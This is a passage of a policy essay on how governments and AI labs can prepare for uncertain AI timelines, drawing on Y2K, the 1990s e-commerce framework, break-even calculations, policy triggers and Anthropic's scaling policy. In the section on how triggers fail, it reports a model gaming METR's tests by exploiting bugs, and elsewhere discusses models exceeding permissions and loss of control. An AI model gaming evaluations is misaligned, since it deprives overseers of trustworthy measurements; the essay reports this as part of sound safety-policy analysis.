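The Clinton administration concluded that the government should mostly stay out of online commerce. Private companies would lead, industry would regulate itself where possible, and governments would impose no new taxes or tariffs on online trade. President Clinton directed federal agencies to follow these principles (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997). The officials' main argument was that rules for a fast-moving technology would probably be out of date by the time they took effect. Dean Ball makes a similar argument about AI today. The officials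 made an exception for privacy. If companies failed to protect it, the administration would "reevaluate this policy", but it set no deadline and did not define failure.

The forecast was right, and if anything too low for the longer run. Online retail sales in the United States grew from more than $25 billion in 2000 to more than $1 trillion a year now. Self-regulation of privacy was less successful. Congress passed a law to protect children's data in 1998. In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, concluded that self-regulation had fallen short for adults too and asked Congress for a general online privacy law. Congress had still not passed one 25 years later.

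Online shopping also grew rapidly in Europe, which had stricter privacy rules from the start, so light regulation may not explain the growth in online sales. Light rules may have helped American companies become the largest in the world, but the American home market, venture capital and an early lead are at least as plausible explanations.

Officials knew about the privacy problem in 1997, since they devoted a chapter of the framework to it, but they underestimated how hard it would be to change course. They wanted a quick agreement against internet tariffs "before vested interests form to protect those tariffs". Vested interests can also form when a government leaves an industry alone. By the time the case for a privacy law was strong, large companies had built their businesses on collecting personal data and had good reason to oppose one.

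### The year-2000 computer fault

Programmers in the 1950s and 1960s saved expensive memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer in 2000 might read "00" as 1900. In *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999), a US Senate special committee called this a "worldwide collective crisis". The committee's chairman, Robert Bennett, had said in June 1998 that he did not know whether to expect a "bump in the road" or a worldwide recession (quoted in FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*).

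American businesses and governments spent about $100 billion on the Y2K problem, including about $8.5 billion in federal spending, according to the committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). Congress passed one law that limited the liability of companies that shared information about the problem in good faith, and another to discourage frivolous lawsuits.

The failures that occurred were minor. Some Medicare payments were late, some credit card companies billed customers twice, and a spy satellite system worked less well for a time. The committee concluded that the spending had been necessary, but it was hardly neutral, having spent two years urging people to prepare.

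A calm January does not show that the money was wasted, because successful preparation would also have produced one. The table starts with a 50% belief that the fault was dangerous and uses Bayes' rule to update it after no disaster occurs. The percentages are invented, but they show why a calm January in a country that did little to prepare is better evidence of whether the fault was dangerous.

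| Country's preparation | Chance of calm if the fault was dangerous | Chance of calm if it was harmless | Belief that it was dangerous, after a calm January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 95% | 100% | 49% |
| Light | 20% | 100% | 17% |

When a poorly prepared country avoids serious disruption, that is strong evidence that the danger was exaggerated, while the same outcome in a well-prepared country is almost no evidence either way. Most analysts agreed that Italy, Spain and Russia had spent less per person than the United States, and they too avoided serious disruption.

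However, these countries were a poor test because they had fewer computers and simpler connections between them. Those that started late could use American tools and learn from American mistakes. Many organisations set their clocks back, which postponed the problem, and others switched to manual operation or kept extra staff ready. Multinational companies repaired their own systems abroad. If such advantages raised the chance of a calm January despite a real danger from 20% to 70%, then a calm January would lower the probability that the danger was real only to 41%.

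Governments also hid Y2K problems. The Senate committee found 32 countries that had officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many there. Bennett thought people abroad kept quiet out of embarrassment, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

Spending per computer is a better comparison than spending per person. One estimate in the committee's report put worldwide spending at $320 billion, including $134 billion in the United States, which had about a quarter of the world's computer assets. On those figures, America spent roughly twice as much per unit of computing equipment as the rest of the world. Some of the extra spending was probably unnecessary, though America's more complex systems may have cost more to repair. We can learn little from this comparison about what would have happened if everyone had done nothing, because no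 large economy tried that.

In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts expected 2–3% of embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as pumps and medical devices, to fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 lowered the estimate to 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. Officials could have tested a good sample of chips two years earlier at little cost, which might have avoided many repairs.

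### Right about the technology, wrong about the policy

Japan's planners were right that computers would increasingly use many processors in parallel, and that AI would matter. American officials were right that reactors could supply a lot of electricity and that people would shop online. But being right about these things was not enough to determine which kind of AI research to fund, how many reactors the United States would need, or whether companies would protect their customers' privacy. A government that correctly expects AI to transform the economy can make the same kinds of mistake.

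The cost of a mistake depended largely on whether anyone could undo the decision. MITI's annual spending on the Fifth Generation and its successor fell from ¥7.2 billion to ¥1.3 billion in two years, and most of the researchers went back to their companies or moved to universities. A utility with a half-built reactor, however, had to either finish a plant it might not need or abandon it and keep paying the debt. Today's data centres are more like reactors in this respect, although owners can add chips to a site in stages.

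The money spent on the year-2000 problem could not be recovered either, but the date was fixed, so waiting was not an option. Some of the money paid for new systems that organisations would have bought later anyway, which reduced the real cost of being too cautious.

Four cases cannot show how often governments get such decisions right. Two are famous because they disappointed people, and three are American. No government in these cases dismissed a technology that then transformed society within a few years, which is the mistake that people with short AI timelines fear most. The closest case is the US defence agency's decision to cut AI funding in the 1970s, which did little obvious harm because the technology took decades to fulfil its promise.

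AI may also differ from all four cases. It already does part of the work of improving AI, while no reactor could design a cheaper one. If that loop becomes self-sustaining, the history of nuclear power will be a poor guide to how fast AI improves. AI also has far more paying customers than the Fifth Generation did, so governments are less likely to end up backing something that no company wants. Unlike with the year-2000 fault, nobody knows when the danger from AI would arrive, and there is no standard repair.

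If a government prepares for dangerous AI and nothing happens, people will argue about whether the preparation worked, as they did about Y2K in 2000. Comparing countries will be even harder with AI. If the United States made a model safer before its release, countries that had spent nothing on safety would benefit too, and the lack of harm there would wrongly suggest that nobody had needed to prepare.

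## How should governments and labs act while the timing is uncertain?

Governments may lose far more by failing to prepare for a real transformation than they would waste by preparing for one that never comes. They can weigh these two mistakes against each other without knowing when AI will transform the economy, if they are willing to guess at a few numbers.

### When is preparation worth its cost?

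Take some invented figures. Preparing costs C = $50 billion, a rapid transformation would cost an unprepared country L = $5 trillion, and preparation averts a share e of that loss. If p is the probability of such a transformation, preparing is worthwhile when

p · e · L > C

If preparation averts 5% of the loss, it saves $250 billion when the transformation comes, so p has to be above 20% to justify preparing. If it averts 10%, it saves $500 billion, and p only has to be above 10%. Economists gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 14% chance, which is between these thresholds. On these numbers, whether to prepare depends mostly on how well the policy works. At 14%, it has to avert at least 7% of the loss.

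Preparing for nothing can also do harm beyond its cost, for instance if new rules keep useful products off the market. Call this harm H, set it at $50 billion, and count it only when no transformation comes. The condition becomes

p · e · L > C + (1 − p) · H

| Share of the loss averted | Break-even p without false-alarm harm | Break-even p with $50 billion of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 40% | 57% |
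| 5% | 20% | 33% |
| 10% | 10% | 18% |
| 20% | 5% | 10% |

A government that trusts the 14% figure and expects preparation to prevent 10% of the loss should prepare if false alarms are harmless, but not if they cost $50 billion.

The 14% is an average of very different forecasts. Karger and colleagues report that the median economist said 10%, while a quarter said 6.7% or less and another quarter 20% or more. The 14% is also a forecast of what AI will be able to do, and most of these economists expected even rapid progress to leave the economy recognisable. A $5 trillion loss should therefore be less likely than rapid progress, unless the loss comes from something that doesn't need rapid progress, such as a large cyberattack.

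Labour force participation is uncertain too. If AI progress is rapid, the economists' median forecast for 2050 is 55%, with an 80% range of 45.5% to 61%. If participation fell to the bottom of that range, a benefits system designed for the median would be short of money for roughly one adult in ten. This is why Karger and colleagues warn policymakers against planning only for the median outcome.

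### Are such probabilities too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think governments should not restrict AI because of an estimate of how likely it is to cause human extinction. A forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, as car insurers do, or with a reliable theory. Astronomers use both when they estimate, from thousands of small impacts, how often large asteroids hit the Earth. Extinction caused by AI has no comparable past cases and no such theory, so the estimates are guesses.

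Guesses about the risk of extinction from AI also differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the risk by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, while three quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less. The participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

A forecaster's good track record isn't much evidence that their estimates of rare disasters are accurate, either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who does too but never gives a figure below 1%. The second would overestimate the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster ten-thousandfold. With a standard scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show that the first forecaster was better.

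Their argument is political as well as statistical. They hold that a state that limits people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people can't reject, and that a guess doesn't meet that standard. They object less to forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, especially when a government uses them to prepare for economic disruption. The economists' 14% is a forecast of that kind. The 75th percentile of the economists' estimates is three times the 25th, while for the AI experts' extinction estimates the ratio is nearly 50.

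The main reply is that doing nothing also rests on a guess. In the example above, a government that could avert 10% of the loss but declines to prepare is acting as if p were below 10%. A reader commenting on the essay adds that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI would probably increase it. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends explicit probabilities because they let the public check who predicts AI progress well. Todd made such a check and found that most recent forecasts of AI had been too slow, but those forecasts were about capabilities, not extinction.

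Governments have to guess, as the reply says, but a guess that justifies a training programme may not justify a ban, because a ban takes away people's freedom as well as their taxes. When p is this uncertain, governments should look first for policies that make sense over most of its range. A good policy should help even if the risk is negligible, as Narayanan and Kapoor want, and also if it is high, as the commenter wants.

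### What waiting is worth

Some decisions are hard to reverse, so it can be valuable to wait for better information, but preparation works less well when it starts late. The next table uses the same invented figures, with p = 14% and no harm from false alarms. It assumes the government will know for certain within a year whether a transformation is coming.

| Strategy | Share of the loss averted if the transformation comes | Expected net gain |
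|---|---|---|
| Prepare fully now | 10% | $20 billion |
| Wait, if a late start does little damage | 8% | $49 billion |
| Wait, if a late start does a lot of damage | 3% | $14 billion |
| Spend $2 billion now on staff and draft laws, then decide | 8% | $47 billion |

Waiting does well in the second row because there is an 86% chance the government never has to spend the $50 billion. If a late start makes the policy much weaker, as in the third row, preparing now is better. A small early payment that makes a late start work almost as well as an early one is worth far more than it costs. But real governments won't know for certain within a year, and the less they expect to learn, the weaker the case for waiting.

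Amodei says Anthropic earlier supported transparency laws, controls on chip exports and better data on jobs partly because these would "preserve optionality". He connects this to the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. Critics of the American government's AI Action Plan called it a "no regrets" document that avoided hard trade-offs. Dean Ball replies in Hyperdimensional that "no regrets" is the right approach for now.

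Demands for more evidence can also become an excuse for delay. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that people used such demands to delay rules on tobacco around 1965 and on fossil fuels around 1985. The paper argues that the first AI rules should make risks easier to find and study. It lists 15 goals for such rules and concludes that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US could all do substantially more. Like the $2 billion in the table, rules of this kind help a government decide sooner and on better evidence.

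### Eight policies under fast and slow change

| Policy | If change is fast | If change is slow | How easily a government can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Reveals new dangers early | Still useful, at little cost | Easily |
| Technical staff in government | They can judge tests and act quickly | They help agencies buy and use AI | Easily |
| Outside testing | Can catch a dangerous model if the tests keep up | Finds ordinary faults | Fairly easily |
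| Resilience | Limits damage, but takes years to build | Protects against ordinary attacks too | Rarely any need to |
| Worker retraining | May not keep pace with job losses | Helps people change jobs | Easily |
| Licensing | Can stop a dangerous release | Holds back smaller labs and open models | With difficulty, once large firms benefit |
| State crash programme | Adds speed when AI is already moving fast | May raise growth | With difficulty, once contracts exist |
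| Pause | Buys time for safety work | Delays benefits for little gain | Easy to lift, but a lost lead may not return |

Incident reporting, technical staff, outside testing and resilience do some good whether AI advances quickly or slowly, so a government can start on them while the timing is uncertain. Retraining is also reasonable, though less so if jobs disappear very fast. The case for licensing, a crash programme or a pause depends much more on the timing a government expects.

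Testing and licensing both involve examining a model before release, but they differ in what the government may do with the result. Amodei's proposal is close to a narrow form of licensing. He wants compulsory outside tests for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under his plan, the government could block a model only on those grounds, with safeguards against political favouritism. His November principles, as Mowshowitz lists them, also call for evaluators who work inside a lab with access like an employee's.

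Kapoor and Narayanan explain why broader licensing worries them in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They call an intervention extraordinary if it acts on harm that hasn't happened yet, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of making laws. The more of these features it has, the stronger the case for it must be. A pause ordered by a president alone would have all three, while a law requiring labs to report accidents has almost none.

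They also doubt that such restrictions would work for long. Limits on nuclear weapons had some success because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They argue that AI has no equivalent and that rivals can match the best models within months. Amodei would disagree that AI has no equivalent, since he credits chip export controls with much of America's lead over China. But even a one-year lead would only delay when dangerous abilities become widely available.

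Lifland thinks a delay of a year or two is far too short. He expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years, longer than any American lead, so he wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate a slowdown with China. Under his plan, if the talks failed, the US would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

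If Lifland is right about how long safety will take, outside testing can't do enough. If he is wrong, a pause would give up medicines and economic growth for little benefit. A government that is unsure could prepare for a pause now and decide what conditions would trigger it. Lifland would object that, by his forecasts, very little time remains to wait for those conditions.

### Resilience

Resilience is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whichever model or attacker caused it. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan use the early internet as an example. Governments did not restrict internet access when malicious programs began to spread between computers. Companies paid people to report security flaws, made browsers and operating systems safer, and tested software automatically. Free tools have for years been able to find flaws on a scale no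 person can match, and defenders have used them well. The change was still painful, since 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

Kapoor and Narayanan would help schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies use AI to find their own weaknesses. To guard against biological attacks, they would improve the screening of synthetic biology orders and keep track of dangerous materials. An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so a government can intervene there without controlling AI.

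Another invented example compares better defences with restricting access to models. Attackers target 100 hospitals a year and succeed at 20 of them. Each success costs $50 million, for a total of $1 billion a year. If a restriction on the best models prevented every attack for six months, it would save $500 million once. Better defences that halved the attackers' success rate would save $500 million every year. The restriction would still be useful if hospitals spent those six months improving their defences. Kapoor and Narayanan accept testing before release partly because it gives defenders time.

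People who disagree about AI's future often agree on the need for resilience. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI but says their policy conclusions may be correct, because defences must keep up with increasingly capable attackers. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Brian Jackson, 2026), published by the think tank RAND, presents resilience as a core part of a competitive national AI strategy. However, nobody has said who will pay for resilience, which makes it easier to support.

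Resilience also has limits. The original *AI as Normal Technology* essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute sorts its resilience policies into four kinds. Some protect democratic institutions, some build the technical and political capacity for defence, and some help however AI develops. The fourth kind assumes that people keep control of AI, so it would fail if they lost control, which is the case that worries Lifland most. Amodei notes that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than hacking, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders.

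Governments have done little to build resilience, even though it would help under almost every forecast. Kapoor and Narayanan think this is because resilience requires many agencies to cooperate and legislators to fund them, whereas a president can act alone to restrict an AI company. They admit that the US government isn't known for doing this kind of work well, which weakens their case for relying on resilience. The government's poor reputation here is also a good reason to hire technical staff first.

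### What economists expect from six policies

Karger and colleagues asked respondents to forecast the effect that each of six policies would have on its own by 2030. The table shows the economists' median forecasts in percentage points, first for the future they expect and then for one with rapid AI progress.

| Policy | Effect on annual growth | Effect on labour force participation | Economists in favour | Public in favour |
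|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining: up to $25,000 a year for two years | +0.1 / +0.2 | +0.5 / +1 | 72% | 79% |
| Unemployment benefits of 75% of former pay for up to 18 months | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 62% | 64% |
| "Manhattan Project" for AI: about $120 billion a year | +0.3 / +0.2 | 0 / 0 | 56% | 45% |
| Universal basic income of $1,000 a month | 0 / 0 | −2 / −2 | 37% | 48% |
| Tax on heavy use of electricity for AI | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 31% | 55% |
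| Guaranteed job at $15 an hour or more | 0 / 0 | +1 / +2 | 14% | 57% |

The "Manhattan Project" would pay for AI research and infrastructure, with money from a 0.7% tax on goods and services. Economists expected it to raise growth more than any other policy in normal times. An extra 0.3 points a year adds up to about $1.35 trillion of output over five years in a $30 trillion economy, against $600 billion of spending. (The extra output would go to the whole country, so the government would get back only part of it in taxes.)

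But economists expected the project to do less if AI progress is rapid, because private companies would already be investing heavily. One economist thought the project would raise growth partly by making the rapid scenario more likely. In the decision rule above, this would increase p, the probability of the event that other policies are meant to prepare for. Only 21% of superforecasters and 35% of AI experts supported the project.

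Retraining is better insurance because economists expected it to help more under rapid progress. An extra percentage point of participation would mean about 2.76 million more people. A 0.5% payroll tax would pay for the programme, and employed workers could also spend up to half their working hours retraining. Some economists doubted that people could learn new skills faster than AI does, so the forecast for 2030 may be a poor guide to later years.

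Economic growth is a poor test of some of these policies. Most economists supported better unemployment benefits even though they expected no effect on growth or labour force participation, and some valued the benefits for keeping household incomes stable. Economists expected a job guarantee to bring more people into the labour force than any of the other policies, but 57% opposed it, often because they thought the jobs would be unproductive.

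The economists did not expect governments to act quickly. The median economist gave the "Manhattan Project" a 15% chance of becoming policy by the end of 2026, retraining 10% and a basic income 0.4%. Some suggested that governments would act only after AI had caused more disruption. A government can plan for that by agreeing now on the policy and the event that would trigger it.

### How to write a trigger

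A trigger is an observable event, chosen in advance, that brings a prepared policy into force. It is useful when p is close to the break-even point, because even an imperfect trigger can turn a doubtful decision into a fairly clear one. Suppose p is 14%, and a trigger goes off in 80% of cases when a transformation is coming and in 20% of cases when it isn't. Then p rises to 39% if the trigger goes off and falls to 4% if it doesn't. In the first table, 39% is enough to justify any policy that averts at least 5% of the loss, while 4% is too low to justify any of them.

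A complete trigger has five parts. The two examples below are invented.

| Part | A trigger for job losses | A trigger for hacking ability |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Employment of workers over 25 in jobs exposed to AI, compared with other jobs | Share of realistic test networks that a model breaks into without help |
| Threshold | The gap widens by three percentage points in six months | More than half |
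| Who judges | The national statistics office | A government laboratory and an outside evaluator |
| Action | Longer unemployment benefits and retraining grants begin | Only approved defenders may use the model |
| Expiry | After two years, unless legislators renew it | After 90 days, unless defenders show they need longer |

The job trigger leaves out younger workers because their employment gap already exists and may have other causes. Comparing exposed jobs with other jobs keeps an ordinary recession from setting off the trigger. In both examples, the judges don't profit from the answer. The expiry date requires legislators to review the policy once they know more, which reduces the risk that a rule stays in force after its assumptions no longer hold.

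Many proposals include an action but no threshold for taking it. Amodei would add long-term income support for much of the workforce if job losses became large and permanent, and stricter rules if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft. He doesn't say how large the losses would have to be or who would decide. Ball came closer to setting a real trigger when he publicly promised to change his mind about regulation if models learned to reflect on their reasoning. According to Hyperdimensional, he decided that o1 qualified after experimenting with it for a few weeks. But he alone judged whether the condition was met, and his promise didn't bind anyone else.

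### Is the warning long enough?

A trigger helps only if the time between the warning and the harm is longer than a government needs to collect the data, assess them and act. Suppose collecting the data takes two months, assessing them takes one, and starting a policy that is already law takes one more. The government then needs four months. If Congress starts writing the law only after the warning and takes three years to put it into effect, the government needs 39 months.

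When a capability doubles at a steady rate, the right threshold for acting depends on how long a government needs to respond. Suppose AI becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a person a working year, or 2,000 hours, and that task lengths keep doubling every 3.6 months, as METR found in November. A government that needs four months to respond has to set its threshold at about 930 hours. One that needs 39 months would have to set it at about one hour, which AI passed long ago. If the trend continues, models will reach 930 hours in spring 2028. Congress therefore has a bit more than a year to pass a law that takes effect when AI reaches the threshold, but it no longer has time to wait until then to write the law.

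The real warning may be even shorter. In a forecast published on November 10, 2026, Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If METR's report on Anthropic had been a trigger, it would have given two to 14 months' notice by that forecast, so only a law that already existed would have helped.

Governments can waste a long warning if they measure too slowly. In the retraining programme that Karger and colleagues described, a panel of economists meets every two years to list the industries at high risk of automation. At the pace METR measured, the tasks that AI can complete would become about a hundred times longer between meetings. A statistics office that applied a fixed rule to monthly data could add an industry to the list within weeks.

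A government can write triggers for fast change even if it doesn't expect fast change. If change is slow, the triggers never go off, and the government pays for little more than the measurements.

### A lab's decision to delay a model

A lab can act much faster than a legislature because its leaders can stop a training run without passing a law. But it has to decide whether to train a model before that model exists, so at that stage it can only test earlier models and its own safeguards.

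Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was an early attempt at such a trigger. It required Anthropic to have stricter safeguards in place if a model reached a certain level of ability, for example in biology. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and release if it couldn't provide adequate safeguards before reaching the next level. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to build better filters against chemical and biological weapons, and it switched those filters on in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU later drew on the idea.

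In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei gives a date for ending Anthropic's six-week delay but no threshold, so outsiders can't tell whether the company will have met its own standard when training starts in January.

A trigger for that decision could have the same five parts. Outside experts would try to steal the weights of an existing model and count how often it exceeds its permissions in tests. The lab would publish a limit for each measure. The experts would report to a board committee, and training would not start until they confirmed that the lab had met both limits. If the lab still had not met them after 90 days, the committee would have to publish its reasons before extending the delay or changing a limit.

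The outside judge matters because a lab bears only part of the harm it might cause. Suppose a delay costs the lab $1.6 billion and makes a disaster one percentage point less likely. The disaster would cost the public $500 billion, of which the lab would bear $50 billion. The delay is worth $5 billion to the public but only $500 million to the lab, so a lab that cared only about money would not delay. It would delay on its own only if doing so made the disaster more than 3.2 percentage points less likely. A liability law would narrow this gap by making the lab pay for more of the damage.

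Testing a finished model takes time too. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, long enough for the length of tasks that the best models can complete to grow by about 63%. A fixed waiting period avoids part of this problem because nobody has to prove that a model is dangerous before the wait begins. Amodei, quoted by Gould and Bostock, calls his proposed wait of 60 to 90 days "a control rod" for the automation of AI research. However, a fixed wait delays harmless models for as long as dangerous ones.

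### How triggers fail

People can game a measurement once money depends on it. The electricity tax in the survey by Karger and colleagues applies to organisations whose AI uses more than 100,000 megawatt-hours a year, and charges $50 for each megawatt-hour above that. A company that uses 180,000 would owe $4 million. If it could split into two equal companies, it would owe nothing, and one economist in the survey expected firms to avoid the tax cheaply. AI models can also distort results. GPT-5.6 Sol did so by exploiting bugs in METR's tests. Using several measurements and keeping some of the tests secret makes gaming harder.

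The evidence can also arrive late or be unclear. Anthropic found its thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic adopted the stricter safeguards anyway, but its doubts made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act. A rule can state in advance what happens when a result is unclear, and if the safeguard is inexpensive, it is usually sensible to switch it on.

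The most serious way a trigger can fail is that the people who set it change their minds. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also blamed unclear thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and the need for safeguards that no company could build alone. For example, RAND considers it currently impossible to protect a model's weights against the most capable state hackers. Anthropic replaced the pledge with public goals and regular risk reports, and revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

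Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Anthropic had good reasons to revise rules it could not apply clearly. But it removed the pledge to pause partly because of competition, the pressure the pledge most needed to withstand. The delay in November shows that Anthropic is still willing to hold back a model for several weeks, though now at its own discretion.

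Governments face the same temptation. Because the Clinton administration never defined what would count as a failure of self-regulation on privacy, no event could force it to act. Legislators can make a trigger harder to abandon by writing it into law and having the action start automatically unless they vote to stop it. They could still repeal the law, but they would have to do it publicly, after an independent judge had announced that the threshold had been crossed. A company that wanted to keep selling its model would then have to persuade a majority of legislators to stop the action despite that warning, rather than just persuading its own board, as it would under a voluntary policy.
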